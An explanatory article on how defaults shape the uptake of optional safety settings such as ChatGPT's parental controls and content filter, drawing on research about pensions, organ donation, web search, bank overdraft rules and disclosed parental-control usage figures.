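# Optional safety settings and the power of defaults in consumer AI

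## What is an optional safety setting, and how is its use measured?

Optional safety settings are controls that someone can turn on or off to change how much a software product protects the person using it. Phones, search engines and social networks have had them for years, and consumer AI products now have them too. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT has parental controls, a filter for sensitive content, switches for what the chatbot remembers and whether OpenAI may train on a user's conversations, and a setting that blocks a teenager from using it during certain hours. Adults can also name a trusted contact, whom OpenAI may alert if a conversation raises a serious concern about suicide.

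Every optional safety setting has a default, the state it stays in unless someone changes it. People tend to keep the settings they are given, so the company that picks the default often decides how much protection most of its users get. Even a good filter protects almost nobody if it is off on nearly every account. AI companies have published very little about how many accounts have a given protection on, and much of the evidence on that point comes from older products in social media, search, broadband and account security.

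### Settings and built-in safeguards

Users cannot turn off every safeguard. Developers train the language models behind chatbots to refuse certain requests, whoever makes them. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains how the document separates hard rules from defaults. Hard rules apply whatever a user or an outside developer writes, so a request for help with a bomb should fail however the user words it. Defaults apply unless someone overrides them. For example, a chatbot will generally make fun of a user who asks it to, because the policy against abusive language ranks below the user's instruction.

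The defaults in the Model Spec are similar to those in a settings menu, but people change them by talking to the model. Tone can shift as the conversation does, while truthfulness and objectivity should change only on explicit instruction. OpenAI says the Spec covers only the model, not other parts of the product such as memory, monitoring and the enforcement of usage policies. Most optional settings belong to those other parts, though a content filter can work by making the model itself answer more cautiously. Safeguards that users can't switch off can still fail, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

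An opt-in protection is off until someone turns it on. An opt-out protection starts on and can be turned off. A locked default also starts on, but the person it protects cannot turn it off alone. An active choice has no default. For example, a sign-up screen might require every parent to pick "filter" or "no filter" before the account opens.

Everyday terms for data settings follow the opposite convention, which causes a lot of confusion. ChatGPT uses people's conversations for training unless they turn that use off, and *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo, 2026) follows common usage in calling the switch an opt-out. The user is opting out of the company's use of the data, but privacy from training is an opt-in protection because it is off until the user acts.

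It also matters who controls a setting, and more than one party may do so. OpenAI's *Reduce sensitive content in ChatGPT* describes a filter that makes the chatbot more careful about gore, dangerous viral challenges, sexual or violent roleplay, and content that promotes unhealthy dieting. Adults can turn it on or off. It is on for teenagers, who cannot turn it off, though a parent with a linked account may be able to. In a school's or employer's workspace, the administrator may choose the setting for everyone. OpenAI also has some control because it decides which accounts count as teenagers' accounts, partly through age prediction, software that estimates from behaviour whether an account belongs to a minor. According to OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections*, safe search in Atlas, the company's web browser, is also on by default for teenagers, while some adults can choose whether to use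 it.

### ChatGPT's parental controls

OpenAI launched parental controls for ChatGPT on 29 September 2025. Axios' *How OpenAI's new ChatGPT parental controls work* reports that the parents of a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide had sued the company the month before. The controls require a linked account, which is a teen's account connected to a parent's so that the parent can manage some of the teen's settings.

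OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* explains how parents and teens link their accounts. A parent opens the settings menu, goes to the parental controls page, adds a family member and enters the teen's phone number or email address. The teen receives a link and has to accept the invitation. A teen can also invite a parent, who then has to accept. A parent can link to several teens, but a teen can have only one linked parent at a time. Invitations can expire, and they may not reach the teen's ChatGPT account if it uses a different address.

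Once the accounts are linked, the parent can change the settings on the list, and the teen can see but not change them. The parent cannot read conversations or follow activity live. By default, the parent gets a notification in a few serious situations, such as when trained reviewers see signs of self-harm or disordered eating.

The parent and teen must both agree to the link, but either can end it at any time. If the teen ends it, the parent is notified and can no longer manage the settings or get safety notifications. Axios reported at launch that a teen could end adult oversight whenever they liked. The notice is a real deterrent in some homes and presumably a weak one in others.

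Linking a parent's account to a teenager's used to matter more than it does now. In OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025), the extra content safeguards were opt-in and applied only after parent and teen had connected their accounts. Under OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), published the following August, the company places users in a teen version automatically if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18. The content safeguards therefore no longer depend on a parent. Linking now mainly adds the notifications and the ability to change the settings below, which are listed with the defaults that OpenAI gave in late November 2026.

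| Setting on a linked teen account | Default | Effect when on |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce sensitive content | On | Adds safeguards against sensitive or age-inappropriate content |
| Improve the model for everyone | On | Lets OpenAI use the teen's conversations to improve its models |
| Reference saved memories | On where available; may be off in some regions | Lets ChatGPT use saved memories to personalise replies |
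| Health | On where available | Lets the teen use the health feature and connect health data |
| Codex network access | On | Lets code that ChatGPT runs for the teen connect to online services |
| Cloud browser | On | Lets ChatGPT visit public websites on the teen's behalf |
| Voice Mode | On | Lets the teen talk with ChatGPT aloud |
| Image generation | On | Lets the teen create and edit images |
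| Study mode | Off | Starts new chats in a mode that teaches through guiding questions |
| Study hours | Off | Starts new chats in study mode at scheduled times |
| Quiet hours | Off | Blocks ChatGPT at scheduled times |

Eight of the eleven settings start on, but only one of these, the sensitive content setting, adds a safeguard. Each of the other seven enables a feature or permits a use of data, and a parent who wants less of either has to turn it off. The three settings that start off would all restrict or redirect the teen's use if they were on. So for ten of the eleven settings, a parent who links the accounts and changes nothing leaves the teen with the fuller version of the product.

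Some of the defaults in the table are defensible. Plenty of parents will want their child to have image generation, and study mode is a teaching aid more than a safety measure (teens can switch it on themselves). It is harder to argue that teenagers benefit from having their conversations used for training, or from having no quiet hours scheduled if the worry is late-night use. A count of settings that are "on" would mix all of these together, so readers of a company's claim that protections are on by default have to ask which ones.

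The table also shows that a teen can get around a lock. A teen cannot change quiet hours while the link lasts, but can end the link, so the lock holds only as long as the teen accepts it. The safeguard on sensitive content is harder to remove because it comes with the teen version of ChatGPT. Unlinking does not take a teen off that version, provided that OpenAI has recognised the account as a teenager's.

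### Uptake, retention and the denominator

Two measures describe how people use a setting. The uptake rate is the share of eligible accounts with the setting on. The retention rate is the share of accounts that keep it on, among those where it was initially on.

uptake rate = accounts with the setting on ÷ all eligible accounts

retention rate = accounts that still have it on ÷ accounts that had it on

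Retention and uptake can differ widely. Suppose a hypothetical chatbot has 1,000,000 teen accounts and its quiet hours are opt-in. Parents turn them on for 20,000 accounts, and 18,000 still have them on a year later. Retention is 90%, but uptake is 1.8%. If the company instead turns quiet hours on for all 1,000,000 accounts, and 900,000 still have them on a year later, retention and uptake are both 90%. The default effect is the difference in uptake between the opt-out and opt-in versions, here about 88 percentage points.

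The two retention figures are equal, but they are evidence of different things. Parents who sought out quiet hours already wanted them, so few would be expected to turn them off. Researchers call this distortion a selection effect, because people who choose a protection differ from those who do not. Retention among people who never asked for the setting is better evidence that they tolerate it, although some will not have noticed it. High retention under a locked default is even weaker evidence of what the protected person wants, because that person could not turn the setting off alone.

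Most problems with published figures come from the choice of denominator. Suppose the same imaginary chatbot has 1 million teen accounts, of which 20,000 have quiet hours on and 50,000 have a linked parent, and that the parents of 100,000 teens know the feature exists. Quiet hours are then on for 2% of all teen accounts, 40% of linked accounts, and 20% of accounts whose parents know about the feature. A company could truthfully announce the 40%, but only the 2% shows how many teenagers the setting protects. The other two figures help show where families stop short of using the setting. A low share among people who know about it, for example, suggests that the cause is something other than poor publicity.

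In *Hoovered up as a data point*, Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues (2025) asked 211 British adults who used chatbots what they had done to protect their privacy. Fifteen of them (7.1%) had stopped the company from training on their chats, and only 61 (28.9%) had known that they could. About a quarter of those who knew about the option had therefore used it. (The paper also reports that three-quarters of them had not, but it prints the count as 41 of 61, which would be two-thirds; 46 would match three-quarters.) Not knowing about the setting explains much of the low figure, but not all of it.

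Uptake among "all eligible accounts" depends on which accounts the company counts as eligible. If a 14-year-old signs up with an adult's date of birth and the company doesn't notice, that account is missing from the count of teen accounts, which makes uptake look higher. Survey results also depend on which families and devices are covered. The Family Online Safety Institute (FOSI) found that 49% of families with smartphone access had parental controls on the device. That figure excludes families without smartphone access and doesn't cover chatbots.

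### Telemetry, surveys and interviews

The best source for an uptake rate is telemetry, which is usage data that a product records automatically. A company has to store each account's settings to apply them, so it can count them all without relying on users' memories. Outsiders see the count only if the company publishes it or a court orders its release. Telemetry also counts accounts rather than people, and it doesn't record why a setting is on or off, so a filter that a parent deliberately chose looks the same in the data as one that nobody has noticed.

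Researchers can use surveys to measure how many people use a setting when companies won't share their counts, and to ask people why they use it or don't. But people report their own behaviour badly. *Do self-reports accurately capture media use?*, a researcher's account of a 2021 meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier studies), describes how poorly people's estimates of their media use matched the logs. *Examining measurement discrepancies in adolescent screen media activity* compared three weeks of logged phone use with the reports of 495 adolescents and found a moderate correlation. Their reports of social media use just after the logging period did not differ significantly from the logs, but their reports about the past year did. Both works deal with time spent on media, which is harder to report than whether a setting is on. Still, someone who has never opened the settings menu can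 only guess whether a setting is on.

Surveys of parents have a further problem, because parents are reporting on someone else. McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,458 American teenagers and their parents in autumn 2025 for *What parents say about their teen's AI use*. They found that 64% of the teenagers said they used chatbots, while 51% of parents said their teen did and about three in ten parents were not sure. A survey that asked only parents who knew of their child's use about chatbot controls would miss many of the families it was meant to describe.

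Malki and colleagues recruited participants on Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and kept privacy out of the study's title to avoid attracting privacy-minded people. Their 7.1% figure comes from 211 people. If the sample were random, sampling error would put the true value between about 4% and 11%, but it was not random, so the uncertainty is greater. The study is still one of the larger ones of its kind. *Beyond PII* (2025) describes user research on chatbots built on large language models as limited, consisting mostly of small interview studies and surveys in one country.

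In *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots* (2026), researchers showed 24 parents twelve machine-written exchanges between a child and a chatbot, and asked what troubled them and how they would want to step in. The parents wanted to see and control individual conversations, which ChatGPT's controls do not allow. The sample is too small to estimate how many parents would use such a tool, but the finding suggests one reason some might not use the tools they have.

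Nezhad and colleagues watched ten computer science students work through everyday tasks on an imitation of ChatGPT, without telling them that the study was about privacy. In the first session, the controls for memory and training were in a settings menu, and the students concentrated on their tasks and showed little concern for privacy. In the second session, a panel with shortcuts to the same controls appeared whenever a student tried to send a message containing personal details such as names or addresses. The students became more aware of the switch that stops training on their chats, and used it more. The study is not a sound basis for estimating an uptake rate, because the students were few and technically trained, the personal details came from the researchers' task materials, and the panel always came in the second session, after everyone had practiced with the interface for an hour.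 It does suggest that people are more likely to notice and use a control when it appears next to the message they are about to send.

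## Why do people keep the settings they are given?

People tend to keep the settings they are given, even when changing them takes only a few taps. *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (Carroll, Choi and colleagues, 2009) reports on American workers whose employers automatically enrolled them in a 401(k), a workplace pension plan. About three-quarters of participants initially kept both the savings rate and the investments their employer had picked, although they were free to change either.

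Research on why people keep default settings comes almost entirely from pensions, organ donation, web search and banking, where researchers could compare people who faced different defaults. Almost none of it involves AI products.

### What keeps people at the default

The most obvious reason is effort. Flipping a switch in a menu takes very little effort, but linking a teenager's ChatGPT account to a parent's takes several steps and possibly an awkward conversation. A little effort is enough to stop someone who cares only slightly about the result. Effort can't be the whole explanation, though, because defaults still have large effects in experiments where people can change them with one click.

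People also put things off. In the model that Carroll and colleagues use, the effort of acting varies from day to day, so it can be sensible to wait for an easier day. But people who give extra weight to the present can keep waiting too long. If setting up quiet hours takes 10 units of bother, each day's delay adds 1 unit in arguments about bedtime, and a parent counts anything after today at half its value, then acting tonight counts as 10 units. Acting tomorrow would take 11 in all, but tonight that counts as only 5.5, so the parent waits. The next day, the parent makes the same comparison and waits again. After a month, the parent still intends to set up quiet hours, but has put up with 30 units of arguments to avoid 10 units of bother.

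Many people keep a default setting because they don't know they can change it. Malki and colleagues asked chatbot users about the switch that stops training on their chats, and most didn't know it existed. Other people know about a setting and intend to change it, but forget.

A default can also look like a recommendation. Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a company's pension plan and concluded that some employees had taken the default as investment advice. A parent who sees that quiet hours are off by default may suppose that OpenAI, which knows its product, thinks most teenagers don't need them. That reasoning is sound only if the company chose the default with teenagers' welfare in mind.

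Finally, people measure gains and losses from the default, and a loss usually feels bigger than a gain of the same size, which psychologists call loss aversion. Someone whose chatbot already remembers past conversations will tend to think of turning memory off as losing personalised replies. If memory had been off by default, the same person might have thought first about the privacy they would lose by turning it on.

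The remedy depends on why people keep the default. A shorter path through the menus helps when the setting takes too much effort to change, and a reminder or a deadline helps when people keep putting it off. None of these has much effect on a parent who has seen the setting and trusts the company's choice.

### A simple model of uptake

Let *a* be the share of account holders who notice a setting. Among those who notice it, let *p* be the share who would turn it on if it started off, and *q* the share who would turn it off if it started on. Everyone else leaves it alone. Then:

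uptake under opt-in = a·p

uptake under opt-out = 1 − a·q

default effect = 1 − a(p + q)

Suppose a fifth of users notice a setting (a = 0.2), and of these, 40% would turn it on (p = 0.4) and 10% would turn it off (q = 0.1). Users then fall into four groups.

| Group | Share of all users | Setting under opt-in | Setting under opt-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never notice the setting | 80% | Off | On |
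| Notice it and want it on enough to act | 8% | On | On |
| Notice it and want it off enough to act | 2% | Off | Off |
| Notice it and leave it as it is | 10% | Off | On |
| **Uptake** | | **8%** | **98%** |

The users and their wishes are the same in both columns, so the 90-percentage-point difference is the effect of the default. Only the 8% who would turn the setting on and the 2% who would turn it off have shown what they want. The other 90% would keep whichever setting they were given, so their inaction doesn't show what they would choose if someone asked them. The true share who would prefer the protection could be anywhere between 8% and 98%. A company would therefore be wrong to cite the 8% as proof that hardly anyone wants it, as would a campaigner who cited the 98% as proof that nearly everyone does.

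Publicity has a limited effect. If twice as many people noticed the setting, uptake under opt-in would rise only from 8% to 16%. If everyone noticed it, uptake would be 40% under opt-in and 90% under opt-out. The remaining 50-point gap comes from people who see the setting and leave it alone because of effort, procrastination, trust in the default or loss aversion, or because they don't much care.

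In the same survey, *a* was about 0.29 and *p* was about 0.25 for that training switch. If the companies had made privacy from training the default and awareness had stayed the same, uptake would have been at least 71% instead of 7%, even if everyone who knew about the protection had turned it off.

The same arithmetic applies to a time limit on Instagram or a filter on a home broadband line. It is simplified because it treats *a*, *p* and *q* as fixed. In practice, a default changes what people want if they read it as advice, and a company can raise *a* by putting the question on the screen.

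### Experiments on pensions, organ donation and web search

Madrian and Shea studied an American company that changed its pension default. Employees hired before the change had to sign up for the plan. The company automatically enrolled those hired afterward, at 3% of pay in a low-risk money market fund, unless they declined. Participation among recent hires rose from 49% to 86%. Many of the automatically enrolled employees also kept the default savings rate and fund, a combination that few of the earlier employees had chosen.

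Carroll and colleagues found a large financial company that had, without meaning to, come close to testing what people do when there is no default. Until November 1997, new employees had to return a form within 30 days saying whether they wanted to join the pension plan. Only about 5% did not return it. The company treated a missing form as a no, but it didn't publicise this, and the form came in a packet with legally required tax paperwork. The company then moved to a telephone system. Employees could call to join at any time, and those who never called stayed out.

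Three months after starting work, 69% of the employees who had to choose had joined, compared with 41% of those hired a year later under the telephone system. The gap shrank to 17 points after two years and 5 points after three and a half. The later group took about thirty months to reach the level the earlier group had reached in three. This looks a lot like postponement, since many of the later employees evidently wanted to join.

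The company did not assign people to the two systems at random, and it changed other parts of the plan at the same time. Most of those changes made joining more attractive to the later group, so the researchers treat the 28-point difference as a lower bound. They could not separate the effect of having to choose from the effect of replacing paper with a telephone line.

Organ donation is the most famous case. In *When and why defaults influence decisions*, Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019) note that people who teach about defaults often show a chart of donor registrations that Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein published in 2003. In four European countries where people had to register as donors, between 4% and 28% had done so. In seven countries that presumed consent unless people objected, between 86% and nearly 100% counted as donors. The 28% rate was in the Netherlands, a country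 of 15.8 million people, which had sent out more than 12 million letters asking people to register.

Countries differ in many ways besides their defaults, so Johnson and Goldstein also ran an online experiment with 161 people. They asked participants to imagine that they had just moved to a new state, and to confirm or change their donor status with a click. When the default was not to donate, 42% chose to be donors, compared with 82% when the default was to donate and 79% when there was no default.

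Everyone in this experiment saw the question, so *a* was 1, and changing the answer took almost no effort, yet the default effect was still 40 points. In the model, about 42% would actively sign up, 18% would actively refuse, and the remaining 40% would keep whichever default they were given. The version without a default suggests that most of this last group would say yes if they had to answer. With so few participants, each percentage could be off by ten points or more, but the pattern is clear enough.

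Actual donations differed much less. After adjusting for religion, education and medical infrastructure, Johnson and Goldstein estimated that presumed consent raised donations by about a sixth, from 14.1 to 16.4 donors per million people. Families can object, and doctors may hesitate to rely on consent that nobody expressly gave. The review *Does changing defaults save lives* (2019) describes presumed consent as one factor among many and urges governments to invest in organ procurement infrastructure as well. A default can therefore greatly change the number of registered donors while changing the number of donations only modestly.

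The most informative experiment on software settings is about search engines. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) had 2,354 American desktop users install a browser extension that recorded their searches, then randomly assigned them to several groups. People in one group had to choose a default search engine, and the researchers helped them set it. Only 1.2% of the Google users in that group switched to Bing. Unlike in the pension and organ donation cases, most people who had never changed the default were content with it, or at least thought they were.

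Another group could earn $10 by making Bing their default for two days, and 81% of the Google users accepted. Afterwards, the researchers neither reminded them to switch back nor paid them to stay. Bing's share among those who had accepted was still 66% after a week and 46% after two months. Of those who kept using it, 38% said they preferred Bing, while 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or been too lazy to. Allcott and colleagues fitted a model to the results and estimated that the effort of switching was negligible but that 34% of users were persistently inattentive. Inattention therefore seems to matter far more than effort for a simple software setting.

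The experiment also shows that active choice is limited by what people know. The researchers paid another group to use Bing for two weeks and then asked them to choose freely. A third of the Google users who had switched stayed with Bing, compared with the 1.2% who chose it without that experience. Many Google users had underestimated Bing. A parent who has to pick a content filter before seeing how a chatbot talks to a child is in a similar position.

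A default that people rarely change can do harm as well as good. The researchers estimated that if Bing were the default in every browser, its market share would rise by 39 percentage points, but consumers would be worse off by the equivalent of $73 a year each, because many would stay with a search engine they liked less. They also estimated that if browsers instead started with Bing and made people choose later, Google's share would still fall by 15 points, but consumers would be almost no worse off. The participants were better educated and better off than Americans in general, and the results may not apply to phones, where switching could be harder.

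Carroll and colleagues derive a rule for when to set a default and when to require people to choose for themselves, known as active choice. Active choice works best when people need different things and tend to procrastinate. A default works better when most people need the same thing, or when they know less about the matter than whoever sets the default. By that rule, quiet hours are a good candidate for active choice, since bedtimes vary from family to family, while a filter that keeps sexual roleplay away from 13-year-olds is a better candidate for a default.

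### How large is the effect?

Famous examples tend to be extreme, so the average effect is useful to know. Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 datasets, covering 73,675 people, that compared opt-in and opt-out versions of the same choice. The average effect was 0.68 standard deviations (*d*), which is medium to large by convention. For yes-or-no choices, the opt-out version raised uptake by about 27 percentage points.

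The results varied widely. In 46 of the 58 datasets the default had a clear effect in the expected direction, in ten it had no clear effect, and in two it had the opposite effect. Defaults worked better for consumer choices than for environmental ones. They also worked better when people saw them as a recommendation or as the status quo.

Time to think may matter too. *The Limits of Defaults* (White and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments, one of them on a nationally representative sample, in which defaults influenced people who decided quickly but had little or no effect on those who took longer.

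Averages like these can be too high if researchers publish their successes but not their failures. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for this by testing whether the results were lopsided after allowing for each study's precision. Their method suggested that eight studies with unusually large effects were missing, and correcting for them raised the average to 0.80. They warn that such checks are unreliable when results differ as much as these do.

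The suspicion is stronger for nudges in general. A nudge changes how a choice is presented but leaves all the options open, and defaults are one type. In 2022 Mertens, Herberz and colleagues pooled 447 effects from 212 publications and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues replied the same year in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*. They corrected for unpublished results and got an average of 0.04.

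That title means that evidence for an effect was lacking overall, not that nudges were shown to fail. By the reply's calculation, the data were about equally probable whether the average effect was zero or not. There was good evidence against an average effect for two categories, nudges that give people information and nudges that help them follow through on their intentions. Defaults belong to a third category, changes to the structure of a choice. Its average effect fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.43. When Maier and colleagues kept only the most precise estimate from each study, the average was 0.23, and the evidence favoured a real effect by about three to one.

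Data Colada's *Meaningless Means*, a post on a research methods blog, criticised both sides for averaging the results of such different interventions. In Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder*, Maier's team agreed that the differences between studies were an important issue. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) adds that both of the corrections that brought the average close to zero assume that the true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. Since 91% of the published estimates are positive, a bell curve centred on zero would mean that many negative results went unpublished. But the published data would look much the same if most nudges did almost nothing and a few did a lot.

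Replication Index then averages only the positive effects, getting between 0.26 and 0.44 depending on the model. An average of only positive effects would be positive even if nudges backfired as often as they worked, so this result supports nudging less than it may seem to. The more useful finding is that the true effects vary widely, which means no overall average can predict what a particular default will do.

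In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) avoided the problem of unpublished failures by obtaining every trial run by two large American nudge units, which test nudges for government agencies. The 126 trials covered 23 million people and increased the share who took the desired action by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the difference to selective publication, made worse by small samples, and most of the rest to differences between the nudges. The trials tested many kinds of nudge, so 1.4 points is not an estimate for defaults, but the gap is a good reason to discount published averages.

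Evidence for large default effects also comes from the company records on about 4,600 employees that Carroll and colleagues studied, and from the donor registers, which cover whole countries. The 27-point average may be too low for a setting deep in a menu, because participants in an experiment are usually shown the choice, whereas most users of an app never see the relevant page. In the model, the default effect grows as *a* shrinks and approaches 100 points when almost nobody notices the setting.

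### When a protective default fails

Defaults are much weaker when a company wants people to change them. *When Nudges Fail* (Willis, 2013) describes an attempt by American regulators to protect bank customers from overdraft fees. Banks had been letting customers overspend with their debit cards and charging a fee, typically $27, for each overdrawn purchase. On a $20 overdraft repaid after a week, that amounts to an annual interest rate of more than 7,000%. About 14% of customers, who were disproportionately poor, paid over 90% of the fees.

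Under rules that took effect in 2010, banks could no longer charge for overdrafts on cash machine withdrawals and one-off debit card purchases unless the customer agreed. The regulators cited the pension research and expected most people to keep the default. The protection was opt-out, but the banks called giving it up "opting in" to an overdraft service, which made it sound like a gain.

By the end of 2010, customers had given up the protection on 15% of all accounts at a group of large banks that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, examined. The 85% retention rate is weak evidence that the rule succeeded, because most customers rarely or never overdraw and the rule made little difference to them. Among customers who had overdrawn more than ten times in the first half of the year, 45% had given up the protection, and at the banks with the highest rates, 66% had. By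 2012, customers at some large banks were giving up the protection on more than half of all new accounts.

Willis doubts that these heavy users simply wanted the service. In a 2012 survey of people who had overdrawn in the past year, more than three-quarters said they would rather have a card purchase declined than pay a $35 fee. Over half of those who had paid a fee on a debit card or cash machine transaction did not believe they had ever agreed to the coverage.

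The banks had countered each mechanism that normally keeps people at a default. They removed the effort by sending postage-paid reply cards and letting customers agree at a cash machine with one button. They made sure people noticed by sending letters and emails, phoning customers and having staff approach them in branches. Some blocked access to online banking until the customer clicked yes or no. Account-opening forms had a box for each answer, so new customers faced an active choice instead of a default.

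Saying no didn't stop the marketing, and nearly half of those who agreed said they did so at least partly to make it stop. The banks also used loss aversion against the default. They began asking before the rule took effect, while customers still had overdraft coverage, and urged them to "stay protected". One bank employee said that almost anyone would agree if told that this would keep their account exactly as it was.

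Many customers were also confused about what they were agreeing to. In one survey, almost two-thirds of those who had agreed said they wanted to avoid bouncing paper cheques, which the rule did not cover. Sixty per cent wanted to avoid a fee for declined card purchases, but no such fee existed.

Willis's judgement that the default failed dramatically to help frequent overdrafters may be too harsh. More than half of the heaviest users at the large banks kept a protection they had not had before. She also cites an estimate that banks' overdraft revenue fell by less than 15%, but that figure includes fees on cheques and regular payments, which the rule did not cover. Still, people kept this default far less often than they kept automatic pension enrolment, and the people it was meant to help were the least likely to keep it.

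In her account, a protective default is unlikely to hold when a firm has a reason to get people to opt out and a way to reach them, and when those people find the choice confusing and are unsure what they want. Employers who enrol staff in a pension generally want them to stay enrolled, so nobody pushes them to leave. Where a firm does push people to opt out, she argues, regulators also need rules about how it may ask and what it may sell.

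Chatbot companies can reach their users more easily than any bank could, because they control the screen people type on. Their motive to push users to change a default depends on the setting. Quiet hours reduce use of the product, and a switch that stops training on chats deprives the company of data, so companies might push users to turn off a protective default for either. A filter for graphic content probably hurts a company's business much less, and may spare the company some lawsuits.

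## How many families use parental controls?

The few companies that have disclosed figures report that very few families use the parental controls in their social media apps. Snapchat and Discord each reported in 2024 that fewer than 1% of their users under 18 had a parent connected to their account. In surveys, between a fifth and a half of parents say they use controls, depending on the app or device. OpenAI does not appear to have published a figure for ChatGPT, so the best guide to how many families use chatbot controls is still the data from older products.

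### What companies have disclosed

*Fewer than 1% of parents use social media tools* (NBC News, 2024) reports the written answers that five social media companies gave the US Senate Judiciary Committee after a January 2024 hearing on child sexual exploitation. Snapchat had 60 million daily users under 18 worldwide, and 200,000 parents had linked to 400,000 teenagers' accounts, or about 0.7% of those users. On Discord, a chat app, 15,000 parents had connected to 15,500 children's accounts. Discord reported about 2.7 million monthly users under 18 in the United States, for a rate of about 0.6%.

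Discord's real rate was probably even lower, because the 15,500 accounts appear to come from around the world and the 2.7 million users from only one country. However, Discord's parental tools were less than a year old.

Snapchat's worldwide rate of 0.7% could hide a higher rate in the United States. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 million of the 60 million young users were American. Even if all 400,000 linked teenagers were American, only 2% of American teenagers on Snapchat would have a linked parent. The 60 million also leaves out teenagers who don't open the app every day, and counting them would lower the rate.

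Meta and TikTok gave the committee no detailed figures, and X had no parental tools. The Washington Post's *Meta says its parental controls protect kids. But hardly anyone uses them* cites unnamed insiders for an estimate of use on Instagram, which Meta owns. According to the passage Social Media Today quotes, fewer than 10% of teenagers on Instagram had parental supervision on at the end of 2022, and only a single-digit percentage of the parents supervising them had adjusted any settings. Together, these figures imply that fewer than 1% of teenagers on Instagram had a parent who had changed a setting. Supervision may still have helped some of the other supervised teenagers, since parents can learn from it without changing settings.

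| Product | Date | Teen accounts with a parent connected | Denominator | Uptake rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | End of 2022 | Not disclosed | Teenagers on Instagram | Under 10% |
| Snapchat | March 2024 | 400,000 | 60 million daily users under 18, worldwide | 0.7% |
| Discord | March 2024 | 15,500 | 2.7 million monthly users under 18, US only | 0.6% at most |
| Instagram | May 2026 | "More than doubled" in a year | US teenagers, number not disclosed | Not disclosed |

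The last row comes from Meta's *New Supervision Tools Give Parents Insights Into Their Teen’s Algorithm and More* (2026). Meta treats the increase as a sign that families find the tools useful, but didn't publish the starting number. Doubling from 1% would leave about 98% of teenagers unsupervised, while doubling from 10% would leave about 80%.

Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, testified in August 2026 in a case that 29 US states had brought against Meta. According to SBS's *Meta touted its teen safety tool*, he could not recall whether Meta had ever disclosed the share of teen accounts with parental controls on. The insiders' estimate, though almost four years old, is therefore still a better guide to uptake than Meta's own announcement.

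### Why surveys give much higher figures

FOSI and the polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,000 American children aged 10 to 17 and 1,000 of their parents in early 2025. FOSI's *Parental Controls for Online Safety are Underutilized, New Study Finds* (2025) reports that about half of parents used controls on tablets, 47% on smartphones and 35% on game consoles. Fortune (2025) reports the survey's figures for desktop computers (46%), laptops (43%) and smart TVs (38%).

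Those questions were about devices. Two years earlier, in the *Aura Parental Controls Survey* (2023), Ipsos had asked parents whether they used the parental controls on each type of app their children used. The poll was for Aura, a company that sells online safety products.

| Type of app | Examples Ipsos gave | Parents who said they used the controls |
|---|---|---|
| Video streaming | YouTube, Netflix | 50% |
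| Gaming | Roblox, Steam | 36% |
| Video and image sharing | Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat, Facebook | 29% |
| Microblogging | Twitter, Threads | 23% |
| Interest-based chat | Reddit, Discord | 19% |

The 19% figure for apps like Discord is more than thirty times the rate Discord reported. Only 169 parents answered that question, but a sampling error of about six points either way is far too small to explain the gap.

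Parents and companies give different figures partly because they count different things. A parent who limits screen time through the phone's own settings is using a parental control, but Snapchat has no linked account to count. The phone's settings can also block a chatbot app or limit its hours, but they can't change what the chatbot remembers or how it handles a conversation about self-harm.

The survey also groups several apps together, so a parent who uses the controls on any one of them can answer yes. Suppose every child in the video and image sharing group used all four named apps, and the 29% of parents had each set up controls on just one app, with those parents split evenly among the four. The rate for each app would then be about 7%, which is compatible with the estimate for Instagram but about ten times Snapchat's figure.

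The children's ages also matter because Ipsos surveyed parents of children of any age under 18, including small children who watch cartoons on YouTube, while Snapchat's count consists mostly of teenagers. And parents can't report on an app they don't know their child uses, whereas Snapchat counts that child's account like any other.

Some parents probably overstate their use of parental controls. Ipsos polled parents in August 2023, when Discord had only just launched its parental tools. Among parents whose children used apps like Twitter and Threads, 23% said they used the controls there, although X, formerly Twitter, still had none when it answered the Senate the next year. Some of these parents may have meant Threads, and the 23% amounts to only about 25 people. But many may have been thinking of a phone setting or a household rule, or may have said yes because it seemed the responsible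 answer.

Parents may also not know how their controls are set. Stephen Balkam, who heads FOSI, told Fortune that in an earlier survey many parents admitted asking their children to help set up the controls.

The company counts are much better evidence than the surveys for how many teenagers a particular app's safety tool covers. The surveys are more useful as a sign that many parents want some control and are willing to act on that, often in places the app's own count would miss.

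### Why parents don't use the controls

Ipsos asked 381 parents why they did not use the controls on at least one type of app, and let them give more than one reason. Sixty per cent said they trusted their children to make good decisions, 29% hadn't known that the services had controls, 13% thought the controls were ineffective, 9% found them hard to set up, and 8% trusted the services to be safe.

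The low figure for difficulty fits the search engine experiment by Allcott and colleagues, in which inattention mattered far more than effort. However, parents who had never opened the settings had little way of knowing how hard they were to use.

Trust is a good reason to leave a 17-year-old unsupervised, which suggests that some of the low uptake is a deliberate choice. But it is also an easy answer for a parent who has never thought about the question. In the same survey, 78% of parents whose children used video and image sharing apps were at least somewhat concerned about that use. A parent can trust a child and still worry about strangers, so the answers don't contradict each other, but this level of concern makes it hard to interpret the 60% as contentment with the apps.

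Ignorance of parental controls is probably more common than the 29% implies. When Ipsos asked parents whether video and image sharing apps had parental controls, 43% said yes, 20% said no and 37% didn't know. For apps like Discord and Reddit, 59% didn't know.

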